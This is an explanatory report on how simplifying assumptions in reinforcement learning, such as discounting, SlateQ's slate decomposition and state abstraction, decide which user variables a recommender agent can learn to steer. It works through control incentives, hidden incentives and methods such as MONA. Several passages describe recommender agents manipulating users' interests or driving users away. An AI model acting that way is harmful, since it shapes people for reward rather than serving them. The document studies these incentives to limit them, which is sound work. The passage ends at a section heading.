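# How simplifying assumptions in reinforcement learning decide what an agent can steer

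## Control, influence and factorization: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train programs that play games, choose advertisements or control robots, and it is now part of the training of large language models.

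Problems of realistic size are too big to solve directly, so designers simplify them. They score the items of a list one at a time, reduce a person to a row of numbers, assume that the agent does not affect some parts of the world, and stop counting rewards after some point. These choices make training feasible, but they also determine which parts of the world the agent can learn to change on purpose, and designers seldom write that consequence down. Research on this subject is spread across recommender systems, the theory of states that an agent cannot affect, the causal analysis of incentives, and the training of language-model agents. These fields sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

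### A news feed as a decision problem

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. For example, a feed might show one reader one story a day, either local news or politics, for two days. The *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, which here is whether the reader's interest in politics is low or high and whether it is raining. The *action* is the choice of story. A *transition* function gives the probability of each possible next state for the present state and action. The *reward* is the number of clicks, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much tomorrow's clicks count relative to today's. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state without knowing the earlier history.

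In an invented example, a local story earns 0.5 clicks on average, and a politics story earns 0.3 from a reader with low interest and 0.9 from one with high interest. On the half of days when it rains, people stay indoors and either story earns 0.1 more. A politics story shown today turns low interest into high interest by tomorrow, while a local story does not change interest.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *Q-value* of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. For the best policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes in this form:

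$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is today's reward plus the discounted value of the best the agent can do afterwards. Suppose the first day is dry, the reader's interest is low and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A local story is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.995, where 0.55 is tomorrow's 0.5 clicks plus 0.05 for the even chance of rain. A politics story is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.155, so the agent shows politics, giving up 0.2 clicks today for a more political reader tomorrow. At $\gamma = 0$, which Murphy calls "completely myopic", the values are 0.5 for local and 0.3 for politics, so the agent shows the local story. The two values are equal at $\gamma = 0.5$, and the agent shows politics when $\gamma$ is higher.

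### Factorization and the claims inside it

The reader's interest is an *endogenous* variable: the agent's actions can affect it. The weather is *exogenous*: it evolves the same way whatever the agent does. With $i$ for interest and $w$ for weather, a designer who knows this can write the transition function as a product:

$$P(i', w' \mid i, w, a) = P(i' \mid i, a)\; P(w' \mid w)$$

This is a *factorization*, a large problem written as smaller parts under an assumption of independence. The full table of transition probabilities has 32 entries and the two small ones have 12 between them. The saving grows quickly. A feed that tracks interest in twenty topics, each low or high, already has more than a million interest states, and Murphy points out that exact solution becomes intractable when the state space is a product of several sets. Nor does the designer need the weather to choose a story,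 since in this example it adds the same amount to both Q-values and cancels. (A theorem about exogenous states makes the cancellation general when the rewards also add up in this way.)

The weather factor omits $a$. This is a *controllability assumption*, a claim about which variables the agent's actions can affect, and it is true of the weather. But the algebra also lets a designer drop $a$ from the interest factor, whether or not the claim is true there. The contextual bandit, a very common model, drops it for the whole state. Murphy defines a contextual bandit as a model whose next state depends on neither the action nor the previous state. He gives online advertising as an application, where the state describes the web page and the action is the advertisement. A news feed built this way models the reader's interest in politics, like the weather, as something its actions cannot affect.

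### What the agent can change and what it can learn to change

In what follows, a variable is *steerable* only if the action can change it in the world, the learning signal carries that change back to the action, and the change raises reward. These three conditions are easy to confuse.

Rain would bring the feed more clicks, but the feed's choice of stories doesn't affect whether it rains. Long political stories may push back the reader's bedtime, but if bedtime doesn't affect clicks, the feed gains nothing by moving it. The feed can change the reader's interest in politics, and when $\gamma$ is 0.9, it gains by doing so.

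If the designer now sets $\gamma$ to 0, today's story gets credit only for today's clicks, not for any gain tomorrow. The transition function is unchanged, so a politics story still turns a reader with low interest into one with high interest. Suppose that in an election week even readers with low interest give politics 0.6 clicks. The myopic agent then shows politics to get today's clicks, and the reader's interest still rises. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 keeps the agent from learning to cultivate that interest, but the agent's choices can still change it.

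### Causal influence diagrams and the control incentive

A causal influence diagram puts these relations into a graph. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are decisions, utilities (the rewards) and everything else. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the formalism to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In causal models of this kind, "exogenous" refers to background noise that the modeller leaves unexplained, so the weather could appear as an "endogenous" node although no agent can influence it. Elsewhere in this report, the two words have the plain meaning given above.

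In the feed's diagram, arrows run from today's story to today's clicks and tomorrow's interest, and from tomorrow's interest to tomorrow's clicks. Tomorrow's weather also has an arrow to tomorrow's clicks, but no path leads from the story to the weather.

An older concept, the value of control, asks whether the agent would do better if it could set a variable directly. Tomorrow's weather has it: guaranteed rain would lift the feed's expected reward from 1.155 to 1.200. As a guide to behaviour this is too generous. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, observe that on such a test a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of bringing it about. They ask instead for variables that are both feasible and desirable to control. Everitt and colleagues call the result an *instrumental control incentive*,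 or control incentive for short. The agent has one over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]$$

Here $U$ is total reward and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides. $U_{X_d}$ is the total reward that would follow if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision.

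The definition covers one decision at a time, so we assume that on the second day the feed shows whichever story the reader then clicks more. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the optimal first story is politics, worth 1.155. If the feed still shows politics and gets its 0.3 clicks, but the reader's interest on the second day takes the low value that a local story would have left, the total falls to 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.795. Because the total changes, the feed has a control incentive over the reader's interest. The same substitution for the weather leaves the total unchanged, because the weather is the same under either story.

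We can tell whether a control incentive is possible from the diagram alone, without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a control incentive over $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the reward, so the two expectations are equal. For any diagram with such a path, they show how to construct a model in which the expectations differ. In their example, a recommender picks posts, which shape a user's opinions, which affect clicks. The influenced opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks, but the user's original opinions do not, since no post can alter them.

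As Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a graph gives only the structure, and a model adds the probabilities. Many models fit one graph, a point that *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes about causal diagrams in general. A path therefore proves only that the graph "admits" the incentive, meaning that some model with that graph contains it. The system at hand may not. For example, if a reader with high interest gave politics only 0.5 clicks, no more than a local story gets, the incentive would vanish even though every arrow in the feed's diagram stayed in place. The absence of a path is much stronger evidence, because no model with that graph then has the incentive, provided that the graph is right. Everitt and colleagues concede that the method needs the causal relations to be known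 and cannot compare the strength of two incentives, though they add that many of the arrows follow directly from the designer's choices.

Control incentives also leave out side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), whose definition of intention includes the same path test, gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob foresaw the loss of the car but did not intend it, because it did not help him get the money. Covering such side effects requires a broader concept, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) supplies one for AI systems that affect people. It compares how a person's preferences and other mental states develop under a policy with how they would develop if the system did nothing. There is an incentive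 for influence if every optimal policy changes that development. A change in a person therefore counts even if the agent gains nothing from it, as long as no optimal policy avoids it.

### Hidden and revealed incentives

The path test gives different answers for the same feed depending on what the diagram depicts. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, use diagrams to show the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and note that it may differ from the structure that generates the data. For the myopic feed, a diagram of the world has a path from today's story through tomorrow's interest to tomorrow's clicks, while a diagram of what the algorithm optimises stops at today's clicks.

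In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately limit what an agent has an incentive to control. Their method trains the agent only on the current step's reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. They prove that an ordinary agent has control incentives over the states and rewards of every remaining step, while an agent trained their way has them only over those of the current step. They note that the method removes the incentive training would otherwise create, but does not guarantee that the agent will never try to control later steps.

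*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this gap. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour. The paper's example is a recommender that predicts clicks and could score better by driving away users who are hard to predict. A myopic algorithm can hide that incentive. An algorithm that reveals it may still fail to pursue it, because working out which recommendations drive people away is too hard or because another strategy scores higher.

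Suppose the owners of the news feed judge it by undiscounted clicks over both days. Starting with politics gets 1.25 clicks and starting with local news gets 1.05, so the incentive to raise the reader's interest is present at any discount factor, although it is hidden at $\gamma = 0$. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that an incentive has no effect on behaviour if it does not enter the agent's decision problem. But an engineer who tries several discount factors and keeps the one with the most clicks will end up with a value above 0.5. This brings the incentive back into the agent's decision problem, although nobody changed the measure of success or meant to make the feed manipulative. Krueger and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in experiments where an outer layer of training selected among myopic learners. They also warn that hiding an incentive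 does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally, as it did in the election week.

### Where a design can cut influence

A designer can break the chain from action to variable to reward in five places, and the breaks are not equally reliable.

- The state. The designer leaves the reader's interest out of the *state abstraction*, the summary that the agent uses in place of the full state. The agent can then no longer adapt to that interest, but it may still learn to raise it: an agent trained on two-day totals will find that two days of politics earn the most.
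- The transition model. The designer writes $P(i' \mid i)$ where the truth is $P(i' \mid i, a)$. An agent that plans with this model expects the same tomorrow from either story, so local news wins by 0.2 clicks even at $\gamma = 0.9$. SlateQ, a method for recommending lists of items, makes a narrower assumption of this sort: the user changes only through what he or she clicks.
- The horizon. The designer lowers $\gamma$ or ends each training episode after one day. Carroll and colleagues show that this removes some incentives for influence and leaves others. Clickbait pays at once, and a short horizon conceals the loss of trust that would count against it.
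- Credit assignment, the rule by which a learning algorithm attributes later rewards to earlier actions. A feed can have two-day clicks as its official goal and still credit each story only with the clicks on that story. It then behaves like the myopic feed, and nobody could tell from the stated goal.
- The objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, which removes the arrow from influenced opinions to reward. The prediction has to concern the original user and not one whom earlier posts have already changed. The posts go on shaping opinions as before, but the recommender no longer earns anything by it.

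## Slate decomposition: the user changes only through what is clicked

Most real feeds show the user a *slate*, a set of several items, from which the user picks one or none. An agent that treats every possible slate as a separate action has far too many actions to learn about, because $n$ items can fill $k$ ordered places in $n!/(n-k)!$ ways. For slates of ten from a catalogue of only 1,000 items, *Generative Slate Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning* (Deffayet, Thonet et al., 2023) gives a count of about $9.6 \times 10^{29}$.

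SlateQ avoids the problem by learning a value for each item instead of each slate. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which was developed at Google and tested on YouTube. The paper explains that slates are difficult because a learner can't try them all, can't easily apply what it learns from one to another, and has only tens of milliseconds to find the best one before the page loads.

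### From slates to items

A slate $A$ has a Q-value like any other action:

$$Q^\pi(s,A) = R(s,A) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,A)\,V^\pi(s')$$

$V^\pi(s')$ is the total reward to expect from state $s'$ onwards under policy $\pi$. To break this into items, Ie and colleagues start by assuming *single choice*: the user consumes exactly one item from each slate. They add a null item $\bot$ to every slate to stand for clicking nothing. The reward and the transition then become averages over what the user might choose:

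$$R(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,R(s,A,i), \qquad P(s' \mid s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,P(s' \mid s,A,i)$$

This is a mild assumption for YouTube because people watch one video at a time. If they return to the page for another, the system logs a new choice in a new state.

Single choice alone saves nothing, because $R(s,A,i)$ and $P(s' \mid s,A,i)$ still depend on the whole slate. So Ie and colleagues add a second assumption, which they call *reward/transition dependence on selection*. Once the user has selected item $i$, the rest of the slate makes no difference to the reward or to the next state:

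$$R(s,A,i) = R(s,i), \qquad P(s' \mid s,A,i) = P(s' \mid s,i)$$

Now each item can have a long-term value of its own, the value of a click on it:

$$\bar{Q}^\pi(s,i) = R(s,i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,i)\,V^\pi(s')$$

Substituting all of this into the first equation and collecting the terms for each item gives the decomposition:

$$Q^\pi(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar{Q}^\pi(s,i)$$

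A slate's value is the average of its items' values, weighted by the chance that the user picks each one. With 1,000 items, the learner needs 1,001 values per state, including one for the null item.

It learns them from clicks. Suppose a user in state $s$ clicks item $i$, which yields reward $r$, and returns in state $s'$ to find slate $A'$. The learner moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new one:

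$$\bar{Q}^\pi(s,i) \leftarrow \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j \mid s',A')\,\bar{Q}^\pi(s',j)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{Q}^\pi(s,i)$$

This version, a form of the SARSA algorithm, estimates the value of the policy that produced the data. A Q-learning version uses the best next slate instead of the actual $A'$. Ie and colleagues sketch proofs that both converge to the correct slate values, given enough exploration and the two assumptions.

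Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, state the requirement in general form. A designer may treat the selected item as the action only if, given that item and the state, neither the reward nor the next state depends on the rest of the set. Otherwise the action has to be the whole set.

### How a slate steers the choice

The slate enters the decomposition only through $P(i \mid s,A)$, the *choice model*. Ie and colleagues mainly use a family of models in which each item has an appeal $v(s,i)$ and the user picks it in proportion to that appeal:

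$$P(i \mid s,A) = \frac{v(s,i)}{\sum_{j \in A} v(s,j)}$$

If $v$ is the exponential of a utility score, this is the conditional logit model, which is standard in economics and closely related to the multinomial logit.

An agent can exploit differences between an item's appeal and its long-term value. In an invented example, a local story has appeal 2 and value 5, a politics story has appeal 1 and value 8, and the null item has appeal 1 and value 4. On a slate with both stories, the user clicks the local one half the time and politics a quarter of the time, so the slate is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5. If the agent replaces the local story with a gardening story of appeal 0.5 and value 5, the chance of a politics click rises to 0.4, and the slate is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. The agent therefore prefers the second slate, which steers the user towards politics by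 giving that story a less appealing competitor, even though the chance of any click drops from 75% to 60%.

Finding the best slate is mathematically the same problem as choosing which products a shop should stock to maximize profit when customers buy what appeals to them. Ie and colleagues show that linear programming solves it exactly in polynomial time. They also test two shortcuts. *Top-k* takes the items with the highest product of appeal and value, and *greedy* construction repeatedly adds the item that most improves the slate so far. Both can miss the best slate. Suppose the null item has appeal 1 and value 0, one item has appeal 2 and value 0.8, and two others each have appeal 1 and value 1. For a slate of two, both shortcuts choose the 0.8 item and one of the others, for an expected value of 0.65, while the two others together give 0.67.

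In a logit model, adding an item to the slate never changes the odds between two items already on it, so the model cannot represent close substitutes. Krause and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model*, illustrate this with a diner who is equally likely to want Italian or Chinese food. If a town has four Italian restaurants and one Chinese, each Italian restaurant gets an eighth of the diner's visits and the Chinese one gets half. A logit fitted to those visits ranks the Chinese restaurant far above the others, although the diner has no preference between the cuisines. Krause and Oosterhuis instead use the mixed logit, which averages the logit over a distribution of tastes for each user, so the same diner can want Italian on some evenings and Chinese on others. In their tests it produced more relevant and more diverse slates. A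 better choice model lets the agent predict more accurately how a slate steers the click, but it keeps the assumption that the user changes only through what is clicked.

### What the agent can steer under these assumptions

In SlateQ's model, a slate affects later rewards only through the item the user selects. That item affects the user's next state, which affects later rewards. By the path test of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can therefore have a control incentive over the user's choice and later interests.

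Under this assumption, an unclicked item matters only because it made some other click more or less likely. Seeing its thumbnail cannot make the user curious, annoyed or tired of a topic later. If the user ignores the whole slate, ten lurid thumbnails have the same effect on the user's future as ten dull ones, because in both cases the user selected the null item.

In Ie and colleagues' model, recommendations also cannot add items to the catalogue or improve existing ones, though the set of available items can vary from state to state. On a real platform, creators can see what the recommender promotes and make more of it. One of the test problems in *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (2025) includes a simple version of this effect. Each purchase adds "hype" to one of the product's features, and the hype fades over four time steps, so an agent can make a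 product more attractive to later customers by selling it now. SlateQ could represent this only if its state described the products as well as the user.

Ie and colleagues state both assumptions explicitly and point out that in some domains, thumbnails, clips and descriptions of unconsumed items may create "future curiosity". They consider the second assumption a reasonable simplification where such impressions affect the user much less than consumption does, and they list models with lasting effects of unconsumed items as future work.

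However, the second assumption fits awkwardly with their suggestion that the state summarize the user's history, including recommendations the user didn't click. If the state includes these, two different slates that lead to the same click produce different next states, because the unclicked items differ. The decomposition is then exact only if that difference doesn't affect later value.

### A thumbnail with a lasting effect

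The second assumption is false when an item affects the user without being clicked. Suppose a click on item $a$ gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The next state is worth 10, but only 6 if the thumbnail of item $b$ appeared next to $a$, perhaps because the picture is gory and discourages people from coming back. The true value of a click on $a$ is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 without $b$ and 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 with it.

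SlateQ has only one number for $a$ in a given state. If $b$ was present in 25% of the logged slates from which users clicked $a$, that number settles at

$$0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 6.4 = 9.1$$

which is wrong for both kinds of slate. If item $c$ is worth 8 in any company, the agent ranks $a$ above $c$ even next to $b$, where $a$ is really worth 6.4. It also charges the damage to the wrong item. The value of $b$ depends only on what follows clicks on $b$, so the harm that its thumbnail does to people who click something else never counts against it. Removing $b$ would gain 3.6 for each click on $a$, and the agent has no way to learn this.

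The average also depends on the policy that collected the data. If a later version of the system pairs $a$ with $b$ three quarters of the time, the learned value of $a$ drops to 7.3 and $c$ overtakes it, although neither the stories nor the users have changed.

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the decomposition hides the incentive to manage $b$'s thumbnail. The thumbnail still has an effect, which is averaged into the value of $a$. If the thumbnail had made people more likely to return, the agent would have credited $a$ and shown it more often. If some other part of the system tended to put $a$ and $b$ together, the agent would also have shown $b$ more often, and so benefited from a thumbnail effect that its model leaves out.

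A related bias affects predictions of immediate clicks. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how logged data can mislead when some items tend to appear beside popular alternatives and others beside unpopular ones. Fitting choice models to the options that were displayed reduces this bias, but the models do not capture effects that appear only on later visits.

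There is little evidence on how much impressions matter in practice. In the advertising data of *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026), click rates fall as people see more ads, and the earliest quarter of impressions accounts for nearly half of all clicks. Seeing ads may tire people, but only heavy users can have long exposure histories, and they may click less anyway. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate the users of a film recommender that offers only action and horror. After more than 20 pages, the simulated users tended to rate those two categories higher. This result may reflect the language models more than it reflects people, and it does not separate the effect of seeing a film on a page from the effect of choosing to watch it.

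In some designs, showing an item has a lasting effect by construction. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) studies a system that can show each item to a given user only once, so showing it makes it unavailable to that user in later rounds, whatever the user does with it. The learner's objective covers all the rounds.

### How SlateQ performed

Ie and colleagues built a simulator with 20 topics, 6 of high quality and 14 of low quality. Each simulated user has an interest in every topic between −1 and 1, which determines what the user clicks. Each document uses up some of the user's fixed time budget, but a high-quality one gives part of it back. The reward is engagement over the whole session.

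Consuming a document also changes the user's interest in its topic, usually in the direction the user already leaned. An interest of 0.5, for example, moves by 0.075, upwards with probability 0.75. The agent can observe these interests in full. Ie and colleagues chose this setup to focus on "how our RL methods learn to influence user interests", and they describe a trade-off between using up the session now and nudging the user towards better topics for later. So the simulator is designed to let the agent steer users' interests and to reward it for doing so.

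The table gives the average return per session in three tests. The SlateQ figures in the first and third tests are for Q-learning with exact slate optimization, while the figure in the second is for the simpler SARSA version later used on YouTube.

| Test | Random slates | Myopic agent | Full-slate learner | SlateQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 159.2 | 166.3 | – | 174.6 |
| Against a full-slate learner | 160.6 | – | 164.2 | 170.7 |
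| Wrong choice model | 159.9 | 163.6 | – | 167.6 |

In the main comparison, SlateQ's gain over random slates was about twice the myopic agent's. The average quality of what users consumed was also higher, at −0.31 compared with −0.54 for the myopic agent. Ie and colleagues don't report how far users' interests moved. An agent could also raise quality by picking the better documents among those users would have clicked anyway, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from changing users.

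The full-slate learner treats each of 1,140 possible slates as a separate action and makes neither of SlateQ's assumptions. It converges to the best policy in theory, but in practice it had too much to learn from the same number of events and took about six times as long to train. This is good evidence that factorization helps when its assumptions are true, as they are in this simulator, where only consumed documents change a user's interests. A simulator in which thumbnails have lasting effects on users would be a fairer test of how much the assumptions hurt performance.

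In the third test, Ie and colleagues had the simulated users go down the list from the top, paying less attention to each successive item, while SlateQ kept using a model in which order is irrelevant. Its gain over random slates fell from 9.7% to 4.8%, still ahead of the myopic agent's 2.3%. The method therefore tolerates some error in its model of how users choose from a slate. The users still changed only through what they consumed, so the test did not examine that assumption.

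The YouTube trial lasted three weeks and covered a small fraction of users. The production system ranked videos partly by predicted immediate engagement, and the trial replaced only that prediction with SlateQ's long-term estimate. The network kept its structure and existing user features, and it discounted later visits by the time elapsed. Engagement was consistently and significantly higher than under the production system, and users engaged for longer per session.

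The training procedure, as Ie and colleagues write it out, updates a video's long-term value only when a user clicks that video. It also scales the predicted click rates on the next page to add up to one, with no null item to represent clicking nothing, which amounts to assuming that the user will click something there. That part of the estimate would therefore be no lower for a recommendation that made the user less likely to click anything on the next page.

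The trial shows that the method works at YouTube's scale and raises the quantity it was designed to raise. It does not show whether people watched more because the system matched their interests better or because it changed them. Another YouTube method from around the same time leaves the same question open. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that method assumes that at most one item in a set earns reward and that an item's value does not depend on the others. Its correction for sets of items raised watch time by 0.85%, but the experiment did not isolate how recommendations change users over time.

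### Methods that relax the assumptions

Single choice has been the easier assumption to give up. On the short-video platform Kuaishou, people watch the items in a list one after another, and every item can earn a reward. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Future Impact Decomposition in Request-level Recommendations*, therefore drop single choice. But their system sees the user's new state only after the whole list, so they must decide how much of the future to credit to each of its $K$ items. Item $k$ receives its own reward $r_k$ plus a share $w_k$ of the discounted value of the next state:

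$$r_k + w_k\,\gamma V(s'), \qquad w_k = \frac{\lambda r_k + (1-\lambda)}{\lambda \sum_j r_j + (1-\lambda)K}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, all items get equal shares. At $\lambda = 1$, the shares are proportional to immediate reward, so an item that earned nothing gets no share of the future value.

$\lambda$ is in effect a controllability assumption that the designer can tune, and in the thumbnail example it determines whether the agent can learn about $b$. If the user sees two items and clicks only $a$, the discounted future is worth 5.4 when the other item is $b$ and 9 when it is harmless. With equal shares, $b$ gets 2.7 and the harmless item gets 4.5, so the agent can learn to avoid $b$. At $\lambda = 1$, all of the future value goes to $a$, much as in SlateQ, and the agent can't learn to avoid $b$ because $b$ and the harmless item both get zero.

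Neither setting measures what each item caused. Equal shares also penalize any harmless item that appears next to $b$. Wang and colleagues found that weighting the shares by reward improved long-term results, which fits the view of Ie and colleagues that what people consume affects them more than what they pass over. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate model to choose the weights, which brought further gains.

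The agent can instead value the slate as a whole. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes* (2015) did this before SlateQ, filling the places one at a time to avoid comparing every combination. Ie and colleagues objected that exploration and generalization remained as hard as before. In response, Deffayet and colleagues train a neural network on logged slates and clicks to compress each slate into a short vector of numbers. The agent chooses a vector, and the network decodes it into a slate. This method, GeMS, needs no assumption about how many items people click or whether items affect one another.

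In one simulated environment where users could click several items, GeMS averaged 305.3 clicks per session and SlateQ averaged 206.5. When users also disliked repetitive slates, GeMS averaged 254.1 and SlateQ 119.0. Deffayet and colleagues suggest that SlateQ's low scores may be due to its single-click assumption and the top-k shortcut they used to choose slates approximately. The single-click assumption can't be the whole explanation, because an even simpler baseline, which makes the same assumption and also treats the items on a slate as independent, scored 248.1 in the first environment.

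GeMS could in principle learn that an unclicked thumbnail has lasting effects, because it assigns a value to the whole slate. But in the simulator, only clicks change the user. Each click moves the user's profile a tenth of the way towards the clicked item, and a user who clicks too many items on one topic gets bored with it for five turns. *SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023), a later simulator that the same group offers as a general testbed, also derives influence and boredom from clicks. The assumption in SlateQ's learning method is thus built into the simulators that researchers use to test its successors, so no method can do better in them by dropping it.

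*Time-Constrained Recommendations* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2025) models shoppers who have limited time and use some of it to assess each product. The state includes the time left and the items already examined, so an unclicked item does change the state. However, the transition rule multiplies the time needed to assess an item by the click reward, so an item that the shopper examines and rejects uses up no time. Chakrabarty and Pal keep the limit of one click per slate but plan to lift it.

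Other systems focus on how items in a list immediately affect one another. *MultiSlot ReRanker* (Xiao, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) predicts the response to each item in LinkedIn's feed using information about the items above it. On logged data, a simple version improved click predictions by 4.17% on a standard accuracy measure. Without the information about neighbouring items, gains across the predicted responses were only 0.40% to 1.02%. For music playlists and product bundles, which need a different model of the user, *Prompt-to-Slate* (2024) assumes that people engage with much or all of what they get.

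The newest systems generate a whole slate much as a language model generates text. *Once Generated, Ranked* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains such a system at Kuaishou to plan an ordered list and rewards it for feedback on the whole list, such as views and likes. In a live test, it raised effective views by 1.12%. The system can learn that two videos work badly together, which SlateQ can represent only as competition for a click. But its training objective has no term for the user's next state, so it gives no credit for later effects of any item, clicked or not. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), another generator of whole slates, measures fatigue and the discovery of new interests, but it uses offline proxies computed from the slates, not observed user responses.

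## User-state summaries: what the agent can change without representing it

SlateQ learns a value for each item in each user state, so its designers have to decide what that state contains. Because no system can record everything a person has watched and thought, designers choose a summary, such as recent clicks by topic. The agent then treats any two people with the same summary alike.

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each full state $s$ to a shorter description $\phi(s)$. States with the same description are *merged*, meaning the agent learns one set of values and follows one policy for all of them. The context summaries that some language-model agents keep in place of a long history work the same way.

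### When merging states is safe

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier proposals into five criteria for merging. The strictest is exact model equivalence. It allows a designer to merge $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$ of merged states,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

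The two states must give the same reward and the same chance of moving into each group, though they may lead to different members of that group. A looser criterion requires only equal optimal values, $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action. It allows merging a state that gives reward early with one that gives reward late, if the totals are equal.

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarize what each criterion guarantees. The table lists the criteria from strictest to loosest.

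| What merged states must share | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups | Yes | Yes |
| Every action's value under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Every action's optimal value | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the values may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

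In one of their examples, an agent moves through a grid that has a colour. The colour affects only the penalty for an action that is never worth taking. A designer has to keep the colour in the state to preserve the optimal value of every action, but can drop it to preserve only the best action and its value.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate merging of states, because exact criteria are of little use where no two situations are exactly alike, which is true of people. If the optimal values of merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in total reward. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 2, out of a possible total of 10.

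All these guarantees concern reward, so whether anyone ought to steer a variable has no bearing on whether the criteria allow merging. Suppose that political stories would turn one reader into an angry partisan and another into a patient follower of parliamentary debates, and that both would click equally often on everything before and after the change. The two readers satisfy even exact model equivalence, so a designer can merge them without losing any clicks, although the agent's choices affect them very differently. But if an interest does affect clicks, a designer who follows the stricter criteria has to keep it in the state, even if they would rather the agent left it alone.

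### Features made for predicting the next click

Ie and colleagues recommend building the state from the features of an existing myopic recommender. These include fairly stable facts such as demographics and declared interests, context such as the time of day, and summaries of past recommendations and the user's responses to them. The features must, at least approximately, predict the user's immediate response and be *self-predictive*, meaning that further history would not improve a prediction of the next state.

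*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) expresses exact model equivalence as the same pair of conditions and extends it to agents that see only a history of observations. Neither condition is enough alone. A summary that reduces every user to the same constant predicts its own next value perfectly but doesn't help predict clicks.

Ie and colleagues argue that existing features usually meet both conditions. Engineers have put so much work into predicting responses that the features capture almost everything relevant in a user's history. They write that one can often verify self-prediction by inspecting the features and considering what they mean. Reusing the features also lets the new system use the same logs and servers and generalize across users, few of whom produce enough data to learn from individually.

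They cite the YouTube trial as support because its long-term model increased engagement using exactly the same inputs as the production model. The trial shows that these inputs were good enough for a useful long-term estimate, but not that they were complete. An incomplete summary can also beat a myopic system, and the trial didn't test a version with richer features.

Self-prediction also may not arise automatically when a team builds a myopic recommender. The team keeps a feature if it improves predictions of the user's next response, so it has no reason to keep a fact about the user that matters only for next month's responses.

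### Alice, Bob and the missing preference

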